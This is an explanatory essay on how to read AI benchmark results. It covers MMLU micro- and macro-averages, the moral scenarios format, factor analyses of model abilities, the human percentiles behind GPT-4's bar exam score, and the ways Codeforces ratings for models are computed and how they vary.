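The micro-average and macro-average usually differ only slightly, but many of the leads that developers announce are also small. Meta's *eval details* gives micro-averages of 65.6%, 79.0% and 85.4% for the three sizes of the Llama 3.1 base model, and Azure's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* lists macro-averages of 66.7%, 79.3% and 85.2%. The smallest model scores about a point higher on the macro-average and the largest scores slightly lower, so no fixed correction can convert one average into the other.

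Developers and researchers don't all use the same average. Meta reports macro-averages unless it says otherwise, but *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) uses the mean over all 14,042 questions. Some leaderboards also leave subjects out. HELM Lite, an earlier Stanford leaderboard, used only abstract algebra, college chemistry, computer security, econometrics and US foreign policy. Mai and Liang warn that its MMLU scores often differ from those on the full test.

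Neither average is correct for every purpose. The micro-average depends on MMLU's accidental mix of questions, and the macro-average counts high-school history three times because the test's makers divided it into three subjects. A buyer who knows what work a model will do can choose weights to match it. Otherwise, the macro-average is slightly easier to defend and only a little less precise. For a model that scores 90% in every subject, the 95% interval is ±0.6 points for the macro-average and ±0.5 for the micro-average.

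### Moral scenarios

The format of a subject's questions can affect its score as much as the subject itself. MMLU's second-largest subject, moral scenarios, has 895 questions that each describe two situations. In one question, the narrator wears a fake moustache to a costume party and, separately, waters a neighbour's lawn for pay. The test-taker has to decide whether the narrator does something clearly wrong in each situation, then choose the matching combination from four options, such as "Wrong, Not wrong".

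To earn the mark, a model must make both judgments correctly and choose the letter that matches them. If it gets 80% of single judgments right and its errors are independent, it will get both right only 64% of the time.

Morris (2023), in *MMLU's Moral Scenarios Benchmark Doesn't Measure What You Think it Measures*, split each question into two yes-or-no questions, one per scenario. Accuracy was 37% higher on the single scenarios. This overstates the effect of pairing scenarios, because guessing gets half of the single judgments right but only a quarter of the pairs. But the models' ranking also changed. On the original questions, Stable-Platypus2 scored highest among 13B models and Firefly-ziya-13B scored below chance, yet Firefly-ziya-13B scored slightly higher than Stable-Platypus2 on single scenarios.

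Morris's second experiment is more informative because it kept both scenarios in the question. It replaced the lettered combinations with short statements about each scenario. GPT-3.5 Turbo then did as well as it had on single scenarios, and the smaller Vicuna-13B regained 63% of the accuracy it had lost, so the answer format seems to have caused most of the difficulty. The experiment covered only two models and a small sample, and Morris later agreed that the gap seems to disappear with GPT-4. A low score on moral scenarios is poor evidence of bad moral judgment in an older or smaller model, but the format probably matters much less for current leading models.

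The problem also affects overall scores. If a new model gains 30 points on moral scenarios only because it handles the format better, its micro-average rises by 1.9 points and its macro-average by 0.5.

Other subject names can be misleading. High-school European history questions come with long passages to interpret, and Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, classed them as a test of reading comprehension. In virology, low scores came largely from faults in the questions and answer key.

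### Whether subjects measure separate abilities

A chemistry score may be reliable and still measure little that is specific to chemistry. Psychologists check for this with two kinds of evidence. Convergent validity requires that scores on tests of the same ability correlate, so a model that is above average on one mathematics test should be above average on another. Discriminant validity requires that scores on tests of different abilities correlate less. If a mathematics test predicts a history score as well as it predicts another mathematics score, the results give no reason to assume a separate mathematical ability.

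Researchers often study these patterns with a latent factor model. It explains the correlations among many test scores by a few hidden quantities, called factors. With two factors, a model's score on test *i* is

*x*ᵢ = *L*ᵢ₁*f*₁ + *L*ᵢ₂*f*₂ + *e*ᵢ.

Here *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the model's levels on the two factors. The loadings *L*ᵢ₁ and *L*ᵢ₂ measure how strongly the test depends on each factor, and *e*ᵢ is the part of the score specific to that test, including chance error. Researchers observe only the scores and estimate everything else. If the science subjects had high loadings on one factor and the humanities on the other, that would support treating science and humanities as two abilities. If every subject had a high loading on the same factor, a general ability would explain most of the results.

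Ilić and Gignac collected public results for 3,862 AI models, removed near-copies, and analysed the remaining 591 on 12 tests, most of them made from MMLU questions. A statistical model with one general factor and a weaker factor for knowledge and reading fitted the scores acceptably, and the general factor explained 65.6% of the variation. The model they had expected, with separate factors for reasoning, mathematical knowledge, reading and specialised knowledge, did not fit. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 between cognitive tests in people.

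Discriminant validity was especially poor for the specialised subjects. Combined scores for law and ethics, for health, and for a miscellaneous group correlated with one another at 0.98 to 0.99, so in this sample a model's health score added almost no information beyond its law and ethics score.

However, the sample made high correlations likely. Average scores in the three groups were about 51%, with a standard deviation of 20 points, so the models ranged from close to guessing to doing well. Any two subjects will correlate strongly across such a range, just as height and vocabulary do in a group of toddlers and adults. The correlations could be much lower among ten leading models. Ilić and Gignac also removed from some tests the questions that did not correlate positively with the total score, which probably raised the correlations further.

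Other studies have found a dominant factor. *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024) reports that one factor explains 75% of the variation across eight Danish-language tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds the same share for 156 models on ten widely used tests. An earlier study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), found three factors, for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, but it covered only 29 models and its factor model fitted the data poorly.

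In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) argues that the general factor mainly reflects model size. Kearns used the scores of 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult puzzles and language exercises. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after Kearns controlled for the number of parameters. Kearns then fitted five factors to the scores in several ways, including letting model size influence the factors and transforming the scores so that a given gain counts for more near the guessing rate or near 100%, where progress tends to be slow.

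| Version of the analysis | Shares of common variation explained by the largest factors |
|---|---|
| Original scores, without model size | 72%, 16% |
| Transformed scores, without model size | 41%, 37%, 14% |
| Transformed scores, with model size | 41%, 36%, 14% |

Kearns concludes that accounting for size shows the general factor to be an illusion. The table doesn't support that, because the dominant factor had already split before Kearns added size. The transformation seems to have caused the split, so the number of abilities an analyst finds depends partly on the scale of the scores. The remaining correlation of 0.48 is also about as high as the correlation between cognitive tests in people.

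Size could also be a cause of general ability rather than an alternative explanation for it. Years of schooling explain part of the correlation between people's history and geography scores, but educated people's broad knowledge is still real. Kearns's result is more useful as a warning that a general factor found in a mix of small and large models may not help distinguish models of similar size.

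Kearns also tested whether the new factors could predict scores on a task left out of the analysis. The factors predicted scores better than a rival method on 12 of 19 tasks, with an average error of 1.16 compared with 1.47 for the rival, but a difference of that size could easily arise by chance. BIG-Bench Hard contains puzzles instead of academic subjects, so the study can't show how many abilities MMLU measures.

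### One general score or separate subject scores

A single overall score is usually better than subject scores for choosing a model for varied work. It is based on thousands of questions, needs only one comparison, and captures most of what the subject scores have in common. A small lead in one 100-question subject is a poor reason to prefer a model that does clearly worse overall.

Separate scores are more useful when the work falls in one field, because models' rankings change between fields. In *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025), 29.5% of pairs of models changed order between science and a category for art and sports. This is compatible with a strong general factor. If scores are normally distributed, that rate corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6 between the two categories, and some of the reversals will be due to chance.

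Subject scores also show whether a model is good enough at a subject, which correlations can't. If every model scored exactly 40 points lower in chemistry than in foreign policy, the two subjects would correlate perfectly and a factor analysis would find one ability, but a chemistry teacher would still need to know about the gap. Part of such a gap may come from harder questions in one subject, and human test-takers' results can help reveal this.

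An evaluator can combine a model's score in one subject with its results in the others. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026), which analyses 4,272 models on MMLU, points out that scoring each subject separately wastes the information in the others. Suppose a model's results elsewhere predict 90% in a subject, but it gets 80 of that subject's 100 questions right. The standard error of the 80% is 4 points. If true scores typically differ from such predictions by 3 points, the 80% should get a weight of 3²/(3² + 4²) = 0.36 and the prediction the remaining 0.64, which makes the best estimate 86.4%. With 1,000 questions, the weight on the subject's own score would rise to 0.85 and the estimate would fall to 81.5%.

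## Turning an exam score into a human percentile

A score of 80% may be excellent on one exam and poor on another, depending on how people do on the same questions. Evaluators therefore often convert a model's score to a percentile. The conversion takes five steps, and each needs its own evidence.

| Step | Evidence it needs | GPT-4's bar exam |
|---|---|---|
| Grade each part | An answer key or rubric, and graders who agree with one another and don't know which answers are the model's | A program marked the multiple-choice part and two researchers graded the rest |
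| Combine the parts | The exam's published weights | 200 points for multiple choice, 120 for essays, 80 for practical tasks |
| Scale the marks, to allow for harder and easier papers | A conversion chart for that paper | A chart for the multiple-choice part only |
| Choose a reference population | Who took the exam, including how many were repeating it | Illinois candidates in February 2019 |
| Look up the rank | The distribution of scores in that population | About the 90th percentile |

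For some exams, OpenAI could follow the official scoring rules. A Graduate Record Examination (GRE) score is the share of correct answers multiplied by 40, plus 130, so 82.5% gives 163. For others it used the nearest substitute, such as a study website's calculators for Advanced Placement (AP) grades. The calculators used the 2019–2020 scoring guidelines, but the free-response questions came from 2022, so a grade near a boundary could be wrong if the boundary had moved. One or two contractors experienced in grading such essays marked the formal essays.

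### How GPT-4 scored 298 on the bar exam

Researchers from the legal software company Casetext and CodeX, a Stanford centre for legal technology, tested GPT-4 on the bar exam for OpenAI. *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. The researchers used an official full-length set of 200 multiple-choice questions, and the essays and practical tasks from the July 2022 exam. GPT-4 got 75.7% of the multiple-choice questions right on average, compared with 68% for students on the exam board's practice platform. GPT-4's result converts to 157 points out of 200.

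A law professor and a licensed attorney on the research team graded the written answers together, using the exam's six-point scale. They compared GPT-4's answers with good answers from real candidates, and showed samples to other lawyers, who gave the same grades or higher. GPT-4 averaged 4.2 out of 6 on both the essays and the practical tasks. This is 70% of the marks, or 84 out of 120 points for the essays and 56 out of 80 for the practical tasks, which brings the total to 297. OpenAI's figure of 298 includes one more point for multiple choice.

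Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, repeated the multiple-choice part 50 times and got almost the same result, 75.6%. He was less confident in the essay grades. Official graders have a detailed rubric for each question and practise on 30 essays until their grades agree. Katz and colleagues had no official rubric or training, and the good answers they compared against had no scores. They acknowledged that they couldn't reproduce the official process and said they had graded conservatively.

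The conversion from grades to points is also uncertain. The real exam scales essay grades so that their average and spread match the multiple-choice scores, whereas 140 points is simply 70% of 200. An average grade of 4.2 could have earned more or less than 140, depending on how the human candidates did on the same essays. The researchers also gave GPT-4 each essay's sub-questions one at a time because this produced more detailed answers, while human candidates see the whole question at once.

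Despite these problems, GPT-4 probably still passed, because its score of 298 is 28 points above the usual pass mark of 270. Its rank is much less certain. Martínez calculates that scoring nine points lower on the essays would drop GPT-4's essay rank among first-time candidates from the 42nd percentile to the 24th.

### Four groups of bar candidates

OpenAI gave no source for the 90th-percentile figure, and Martínez could not find an official source. The National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), which writes the exam, doesn't publish percentiles for it. The best clue to the figure's origin was a footnote in a draft by Katz and colleagues, which mentioned a chart from a recent exam. The figure matches an Illinois chart for February 2019, which puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile.

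Most people who take the exam in February failed it in July. In February 2021, 426 of the 710 Illinois candidates had taken it before. Repeaters also do worse. In Illinois in February 2023, 35% of them passed, compared with 62% of first-time candidates. The median score on the Illinois charts is about 264 for February and 282 for July.

Recent national results show the same gap. NCBE reported an average of 131.2 points on the multiple-choice part for February 2026 (NCBE, 2026) and 140.7 for July (NCBE, 2026). By July, ten jurisdictions had replaced the old exam with a new one, so the group taking the old exam is changing too.

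Martínez recalculated GPT-4's rank for three other groups.

| Reference population | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays and practical tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates, Illinois | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates, Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The first two rows come from published charts. For the other two, Martínez had to estimate the distribution. First-time candidates averaged 143.8 on the multiple-choice part, and he assumed the same average for the written part, which gives a total of 287.6. Their standard deviation isn't public, so he inferred it from New York's pass rate. His percentiles imply a value of about 35 points. GPT-4's lead over the average was therefore

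(298 − 287.6)/35 ≈ 0.30 standard deviations,

and about 62% of a normal distribution lies below that point.

About 31% of first-time candidates would score below 270 and fail. GPT-4's score is higher than that of 62% of first-time candidates, so 62 − 31 = 31% of them pass but score below GPT-4. That is 31/69, or 45%, of those who pass. The article's abstract gives the 48th percentile for this group, but its results and tables give the 45th, which matches this calculation.

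The estimates for the whole exam don't depend much on the uncertain standard deviation. If it were 30 or 40 points instead of 35, GPT-4 would rank at the 64th or 60th percentile among first-time candidates, and at about the 50th or 41st among those who passed. The 15th percentile on essays is less reliable because it assumes that everyone who passed scored at least 135 on the written part. A candidate can make up for weak essays with a strong multiple-choice score, so GPT-4's true essay rank in this group was probably somewhat higher, if its essays were graded correctly.

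Katz and Bommarito stood by their 90th-percentile estimate, according to Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023). They called it conservative because they had thrown out some high essay scores and used results from before the pandemic, which may have harmed students' learning. But Martínez's July chart is from 2018, so it also predates the pandemic. The discarded essay scores would have to be very high to close the gap. GPT-4 needed about 320 points to reach the 90th percentile in July, which would take an average written grade of about 4.9 instead of 4.2.

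Martínez has the better argument about rank. July and first-time candidates are much closer to what most readers mean by "test-takers", so a percentile in the 60s is a fairer description than the 90th. In their final version, Katz and colleagues emphasize the pass mark, where their case is strong.

OpenAI's percentile for GPT-3.5 was also too high. OpenAI reported about the 10th percentile, but GPT-3.5's score of 213 is at about the 2nd, even among February candidates.

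### Grade bands on AP exams

GPT-4's wide percentile range in AP biology is typical of AP exams, which report only grades from 1 to 5.

| AP exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 4 (62nd–85th) | 5 (85th–100th) |
| Physics 2 | 3 (30th–66th) | 4 (66th–84th) |
| Calculus BC | 1 (0–7th) | 4 (43rd–59th) |
| English Language | 2 (14th–44th) | 2 (14th–44th) |

OpenAI plotted the lower end of each percentile range in its chart of exam results, so a perfect biology paper and one that barely earned a 5 would both appear at the 85th percentile. The chart shows a rise of 23 percentile points in biology from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, but the true rise could be between almost zero and 38. The chart shows no change in English Language, although GPT-4's percentile could be up to 30 points higher or lower than GPT-3.5's.

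The same grade can also mean different ranks in different subjects. A 4 in physics starts at the 66th percentile, above the top of the range for a 4 in calculus. About 41% of calculus candidates get a 5, compared with 16% in physics. Candidates choose which AP exams to take, so a model's percentile in each subject is relative to a different group of people.

### Why percentile points are not equal steps

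Percentiles aren't an interval scale like temperature in degrees, where equal differences represent equal amounts. A percentile is the share of test takers who scored lower, and most people score near the middle, so the same gain in points raises a candidate's percentile more there than at the extremes. Martínez's figures show this for a ten-point gain on the bar exam.

| Gain in total score | First-time candidates | Those who passed |
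|---|---|---|
| 290 to 300 | 53rd to 64th | 31st to 48th |
| 350 to 360 | 96th to 98th | 94th to 97th |

Small changes in test conditions can therefore change a middling rank a lot. Martínez gave GPT-4 the multiple-choice questions with only an instruction to answer, then with a detailed prompt that included solved examples. Its accuracy rose from 70.9% to 79.5%, and its rank among first-time candidates rose from the 64th percentile to the 87th.

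Evaluators who compare percentile gains can also misjudge which exam a model improved on most. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, the LSAT percentile rose by 48 points, from the 40th to the 88th, and the GRE verbal percentile by only 36, from the 63rd to the 99th. If scores on both exams are normally distributed, the LSAT gain is about 1.4 standard deviations and the GRE gain about 2.0. To measure progress, evaluators should compare scores on the same exam rather than subtract percentiles or average them across exams.

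### What a human rank leaves out

A percentile compares a score with the scores of people who took the exam under its conditions. Bar candidates usually have at least seven years of higher education, and most also take a preparation course. In the exam they get 1 minute 48 seconds per multiple-choice question and 30 minutes per essay, with no books. GPT-4 had no such time limit, and Martínez compares having its huge training data to taking the exam with books open. If human candidates had more time or could look things up, many would score higher, and GPT-4's percentile would fall even though its score was the same.

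Candidates also have little reason to aim far above the pass mark, since a higher score doesn't get them a better licence. In the New York State Bar Association article *Why ChatGPT-4’s Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*, Martínez compares this to a military fitness test. A recruit who needs to run a mile in seven minutes may not train to run it faster, even if they could. When a model outscores such candidates, the gap may be due more to how much they prepared than to their ability. This matters less on the LSAT, where a higher score helps an applicant get into a better law school.

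### MMLU's human figures

MMLU has no percentile scale, only two human figures for comparison. The 34.5% for Mechanical Turk workers is a measured average, but the 89.8% for experts is an estimate. Hendrycks and colleagues based it on 95th-percentile exam scores, such as about 87% on the US medical licensing exam, and guessed where they had no data.

The 89.8% figure for MMLU describes an imaginary team with a different top candidate for each of the 57 subjects. No real group of people has scored it, and top exam candidates are not necessarily experts in their field. The figure could easily be a few points off. If half of the total came from guesses that were five points too high on average, the correct figure would be 87.3%, less than one point above GPT-4's 86.4%. We also can't work out a model's percentile from the two human figures, because they don't show how many people would score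 between them.

### Recent comparisons with people

The simplest improvement is to compare a model with people who answered the same questions. In *Comparison of the Performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4*, a study of three German medical licensing exams, GPT-4 got 85% of the questions right and students averaged 76%. *Alvorada-Bench* (2025) compared 20 models with the results of more than four million candidates for Brazil's 2024 university entrance exam. All 20 beat the human average in languages, humanities and natural sciences, and the weakest, GPT-4.1 Nano, fell below it only in mathematics. But an above-average score could be at the 55th percentile or the 99th.

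Published human results don't always cover the same questions that the models answered. *LLMzSzŁ* (2025), a study of Polish exams, tested models only on closed questions, but the public human scores also included open ones. For the professional exams, the public data gave only the number of people who passed. Such figures can help show whether an exam was harder in one year than another, but they aren't enough to calculate a model's percentile.

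Leading models now get most multiple-choice exam questions right. In Descrybe's *AI Built for Law Outperforms ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini* (2026), a press release for a rival legal product, the three general models each missed 13 to 23 of 200 bar questions, so they scored at least 88.5%, compared with GPT-4's 75.7%. The choice of reference population matters less when scores are this high. In Martínez's figures, a total bar score of 360 ranks at or above the 97th percentile in all four groups.

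A perfect score gives even less information for ranking. *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math* (Jung, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 answered all 74 English reading and mathematics questions correctly in South Korea's November 2026 university entrance exam. The free version of ChatGPT answered all 28 English questions correctly but only 32 of the 46 in mathematics. The newspaper warned that this wasn't a controlled ranking, because the settings, timing and use of tools differed.

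Essays still separate models from one another and from people, but they need careful grading. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) used a much better method than the GPT-4 study. The researchers mixed answers from eight models with those of 42 Thai law students and legal practitioners in a mock bar exam. Three official examiners wrote new questions, so the models could not have seen them. The people had three hours to write their answers by hand. The researchers copied the models' answers into the same kind of booklet, and the examiners didn't know that any models were taking part.

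The models averaged 13.1 points out of 30 and the people 12.0. Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 20, one point below the best person, and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 16. The usual pass mark is 15, which three of the eight models and 15 of the 42 people reached. (The paper's text counts only two passing models, but its table of scores shows three.)

Even these ranks are rough. The exam had only three questions, and one examiner's grade decided the score on each. When all three examiners graded a sample of the answers, they gave one answer 1, 7 and 8 points out of 10. The official rules didn't specify how to mark a correct conclusion that left out a key section of the law. GPT-5.4 Pro would have failed if it had scored six points lower on one answer.

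China's university entrance exam offers a much larger reference population. The Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报 tested eight models on the June 2026 exam for *广东高考放榜，大模型“高考全科”测评* (2026) and had two experienced teachers grade the written answers without knowing which model wrote them. Claude Opus 4.8 and the Chinese model Spark X2 both scored 708 in the science track. That would place them among Guangdong province's top candidates, whose exact scores the authorities withhold. But the newspaper pieced the questions together from versions circulating online, and for the humanities track it had to use another province's geography paper.

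Law professors at the University of Maryland graded models on the same curve as the students in their courses. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 got grades from A+ to B. In 2026 the newer GPT-5.5 got grades from A+ to B+, according to TaxProf Blog's *Is AI’s Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (2026). The professors saw no clear improvement and suggested that progress may have levelled off, though they noted that the sample was small. The grading scale could also hide progress, since a model that gets an A+ in a course can't get a higher grade. o3 got one of its low grades because the US Supreme Court had overturned a central precedent in administrative law after the model's training cutoff.

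## Computing a Codeforces rating for a model

To estimate a Codeforces rating for a model, an evaluator usually tests it on old contests, works out where it would have placed, and calculates which rating fits that place. Evaluators who carry out these steps differently can get ratings hundreds of points apart for the same model.

### Scoring, penalties and divisions

In a standard round, each problem's point value falls with every minute of the contest. A contestant who solves the problem also loses 50 points for each wrong submission before the correct one. Wrong submissions on a problem the contestant never solves are not penalized.

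Educational rounds and contests for weaker programmers rank contestants by the number of problems they solve, and ties go to the contestant with the smaller penalty. Each solved problem adds to the penalty the minutes from the start of the contest to the correct solution, plus ten minutes for each earlier wrong submission to that problem.

Division 1 has the hardest problems and is open only to highly rated contestants. Division 2 is for people rated below 1900 or 2100, depending on the round. Division 3 is for those below 1600, and Division 4 for those below 1400. First place in Division 4 is therefore much weaker evidence of a contestant's skill than first place in Division 1. Some large rounds combine Divisions 1 and 2.

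### From a place to a rating

If contestants *i* and *j* have Elo ratings *r*ᵢ and *r*ⱼ, the probability that *i* finishes ahead of *j* is

*P* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*r*ⱼ − *r*ᵢ)/400)).

A lead of 200 points, for example, gives a 76% chance of finishing ahead.

Alibaba's Qwen team used this formula for Qwen's *CodeElo*, a program that rates models on Codeforces problems. Suppose a model with rating *r* enters a contest against *n* people. Adding up each person's chance of beating the model gives the number of people who should finish ahead of it. The CodeElo equation sets this sum equal to the model's rank *m*:

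*m* = Σᵢ 1 / (1 + 10^((*r* − *r*ᵢ)/400)).

The sum falls as *r* rises, so binary search can find the right *r*. This value is a performance rating, the rating at which the model's expected rank equals its actual rank.

Codeforces itself adds 1 to the sum to get a contestant's expected place, because someone with no one ahead is in place 1. The site's founder, MikeMirzayanov (2015), gives this formula in *Open Codeforces Rating System*. His post first omitted the 1, and he added it in a correction a few days later. Before one Division 1 contest in 2015, the contestant tourist had a rating of 3503 and an expected place of about 1.7. Without the added 1, his expected place would have been about 0.7, which is impossible because the best place is 1.

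The difference hardly matters in the middle of the field but matters a lot at the top. The table shows the performance rating for several ranks when every human contestant is rated 1500.

| Rank | CodeElo equation, 1,000 people | With 1 added, 1,000 people | CodeElo equation, 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2700 | No finite rating | 3100 |
| 2 | 2579 | 2700 | 2980 |
| 10 | 2298 | 2317 | 2700 |
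| 100 | 1882 | 1884 | 2298 |
| 500 | 1500 | 1501 | 2012 |

For example, if a model ranks 100th among 1,000 people all rated 1500, the CodeElo equation becomes 100 = 1,000/(1 + 10^((*r* − 1500)/400)). The power of ten must equal 9, so *r* = 1500 + 400 × log₁₀ 9 ≈ 1882.

With the added 1, first place has no finite solution, because the sum would have to be zero and every contestant has some chance of beating the winner. The CodeElo equation avoids this by treating the winner as if one person should have finished ahead. The winner's rating is then finite, but it depends partly on how many people entered. Beating 10,000 people rated 1500 gives a rating 400 points higher than beating 1,000 of them. Winning against a larger field is somewhat better evidence of skill, but the evaluator still can't tell how far above the field the winner is.

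Both versions of the equation also lack a finite solution for a model that finishes behind all *n* people, with rank *n* + 1. Evaluators therefore have to limit ratings at both ends. The rating script in *AReaL*, inclusionAI's software package for training models, allows no rating below 0 or more than 100 points above the best contestant's. inclusionAI names CodeElo as one of the two examples it followed for the calculation, but the script adds the 1 that the CodeElo equation leaves out. It also counts places from zero, so a model that comes second gets the maximum rating, as the winner does.

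### How a person's rating differs

A person's official rating changes much more slowly than a performance rating. After each contest, Codeforces takes the geometric mean of the contestant's expected and actual places, finds the rating at which that place would be expected, and moves the contestant's rating halfway to it. MikeMirzayanov also describes a small adjustment to counter inflation.

If a person rated 1500 competes against 1,000 others with the same rating, their expected place is 501. If they come 100th, the geometric mean of their expected and actual places is √(501 × 100) ≈ 224. A person rated about 1717 would be expected to finish in that place, and the competitor's new rating is about 1609. The performance rating for the same result is 1884. If the competitor had won, their new rating would be about 1832.

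The competitive programmer rng_58 (2017) estimated in *Thoughts on Codeforces Rating System* that about a quarter of a person's new rating comes from the latest contest and the rest from earlier ones. A model's published rating is usually a plain average of its performance ratings, with no earlier rating carried over. Both ratings use the same scale, but one good contest can give a model a rating that a person could approach only after many equally good contests.

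### GPT-4's rating of 392

OpenAI tested GPT-4 on ten recent contests with about six problems each and allowed ten attempts per problem. It repeated the rating adjustment until the rating stopped changing, as if the model kept entering the same contest with the same result. A rating stops changing when the expected place equals the actual place, so this procedure also finds a performance rating. OpenAI simulated each contest 100 times and averaged the resulting ratings.

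In about half of the simulations, the model solved nothing and OpenAI counted its rating as 0. GPT-4's overall average was 392, so if half of its results were 0, it averaged about 784 in the other half. That figure is uncertain because OpenAI gave only a rough share and didn't separate GPT-4 from GPT-3.5. The average would be 713 if GPT-4 solved nothing in 45% of its simulations, and 871 if it solved nothing in 55%. GPT-4's best result in a single contest was around 1300.

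GPT-4's rating of 392 therefore depends heavily on how OpenAI scored contests in which the model solved nothing. If OpenAI had given 500 points for each of those contests, the same programs would have earned GPT-4 a rating of about 642. Both ratings are weak, but the 250-point difference between them is nearly twice the 132-point gap between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5.

### CodeElo and the missing clock

The Qwen team submits a model's programs to Codeforces, so they run on the site's hidden tests. A model gets up to eight attempts per problem. Users choose contests by a range of ID numbers and must apply for access to the submission system. In the results published in January 2025, OpenAI's o1-mini led with a rating of 1578. Only one other model, rated 1261, scored above 710.

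CodeElo leaves out Division 1 contests and makes no deduction for time. A fair deduction would be hard to choose, since a model's speed depends on its hardware and a model can work on all the problems at once. But human scores do include a deduction for time, so a model that makes no wrong submissions will nearly always place above a person who solved the same problems.

The effect is clearest in an easy contest. Nvidia tested its small model Nemotron-Cascade-8B on a Division 4 round, also without counting solving time in the penalty. The model solved all nine problems with a penalty of 46 minutes, all of it for wrong attempts, which put it first among 28,033 people. To match that penalty, a person with no wrong submissions would have to submit the nine solutions an average of about five minutes after the start.

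### Nemotron-Cascade's 51 contests

Nvidia rated Nemotron-Cascade-8B and the larger Nemotron-Cascade-14B-Thinking on 51 contests from January to July 2025, and published the result of each. Each model made eight independent attempts per problem. Because the attempts had no natural order, Nvidia averaged over every possible order. If *k* of *N* attempts are correct, the expected number of wrong ones before the first correct one is

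(*N* − *k*)/(*k* + 1).

If six of the eight attempts are correct, the expected number of wrong submissions before a correct one is 2/7. The penalty is about 14 points, so a 1500-point problem earns 1486. If only one attempt is correct, the expected number is 3.5 and the penalty is 175 points, so the same problem earns 1325. The rating therefore depends mostly on whether the model can solve a problem at least once in eight attempts, and much less on how reliably it does so. This follows the contest's rules, since people on Codeforces can also resubmit until a solution passes.

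The larger model's average rating was 1932, but its results varied widely.

| Type of contest | Contests | Average rating | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division 1 | 6 | 1993 | 938–2673 |
| Divisions 1 and 2 combined | 5 | 2225 | 1895–2631 |
| Division 2 and educational | 29 | about 1967 | 1138–2253 |
| Division 3 | 9 | 1709 | 1699–1733 |
| Division 4 | 2 | 1513 | 1503–1522 |

In Division 3's Round 1013, the 14B model came 22nd and the 8B model came 852nd, yet both got a rating of 1715. The two models had identical ratings in all 11 Division 3 and 4 contests. A cap like the one in inclusionAI's script would explain this, since 1699 is exactly 100 points above the highest rating eligible for Division 3. The narrow ranges in these divisions are therefore not evidence of greater consistency. These contests show only that both models were well above the field, and leaving them out would raise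 the 14B model's average from 1932 to about 2003.

The 14B model solved nothing in Division 1's Round 1024, came last of 857, and received a rating of 938. Under OpenAI's rule for GPT-4, it would have received 0. The 938 mostly reflects the formula and the strength of the other contestants, because solving no problems gives no evidence of how close the model came to solving one.

A single problem can therefore change a model's rating by hundreds of points. In Round 1021 (Division 1), the 14B model solved one problem and the 8B model solved none. The 14B model beat only a few people, but its rating for the contest was 1568, compared with 982 for the 8B model.

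### Chance error in a rating

The 14B model's 51 ratings have a standard deviation of about 354 points. The standard error of their average is 354/√51 ≈ 50 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly ±97 points. With only ten contests, as in GPT-4's test, the same spread would give an interval of about ±220 points. The real uncertainty is probably somewhat larger, because Division 1 and Division 2 rounds held at the same time share problems.

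Comparing models on the same contests reduces the error, as with exam questions. The 14B model leads the 8B model by 143 points on average. If the two had taken different contests with the same spread of results, the 95% interval for this lead would be about ±144 points, so the lead could be due to chance. Using the difference between their ratings in each contest narrows the interval to ±83 points, which makes the lead fairly clear. Their ratings were identical in 26 of the 51 contests, so the whole lead comes from the other 25.

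### How far the settings can move a rating

In *When Elo Lies*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of three choices that often go unexplained in published ratings. They collected 37 Codeforces contests from February to September 2025, with 260 problems in total, and used eight of the contests, two from each division, for the experiments. They tested five models: DeepSeek v3.1, Qwen3 235B, MiniMax-M2, Kimi K2 and o4-mini.

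They tested the effect of submission order by comparing the best case, in which a model submits a correct program first, with the worst, in which it submits all its failures first. They tested the effect of contest choice by comparing each model's ratings across divisions, and measured chance variation by running every model three times on the same eight contests.

| What changed | Largest difference | A smaller difference |
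|---|---|---|
| Order of submissions | 394 points, Qwen3 235B in one contest | 17 points on average for DeepSeek v3.1 with three attempts, 70 with nine |
| Division | 1122 points, DeepSeek v3.1 | 554 points, MiniMax-M2 |
| Repeated run | 349 points, MiniMax-M2 | 29 points, Kimi K2 |

The largest differences are poor estimates of the usual error, though they are the ones people are likely to quote. Submission order can change a model's rating a lot in one contest and still have little effect on its average over many. Nvidia's formula removes the problem of order without any drawback, so evaluators have little reason to choose an order.

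The 1122-point difference is also odd, because DeepSeek v3.1 averaged 2070 in Division 2 but 948 in Division 4, which has the easiest problems. Problem difficulty can't explain that result, but a faulty test program might. MiniMax-M2 and Kimi K2 both averaged exactly 1500.5 in Division 4, which looks like the same kind of ceiling as in Nvidia's results. Some of the differences that Zheng and colleagues attribute to difficulty therefore probably come from the limits of the formula.

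The differences between runs are more worrying, because a developer could run a test several times and publish the best result. In one Division 1 contest, DeepSeek v3.1 solved one problem in one run and none in another, which changed its rating for the contest by 1348 points. That alone moves an average over eight contests by about 169 points, or an average over 51 contests by about 26.

The study's own ratings may also be too high. Codeforces keeps its official tests hidden, so Zheng and colleagues had language models write most of the 13,691 tests they used, and a wrong program that passes these tests raises a model's rating. They also dropped 111 problems with several valid solutions because they couldn't reliably check the answers. Nvidia found that its model often struggled with constructive problems, which ask for any object that meets certain conditions and often have many valid answers.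 Dropping such problems may make a model look better than it is.

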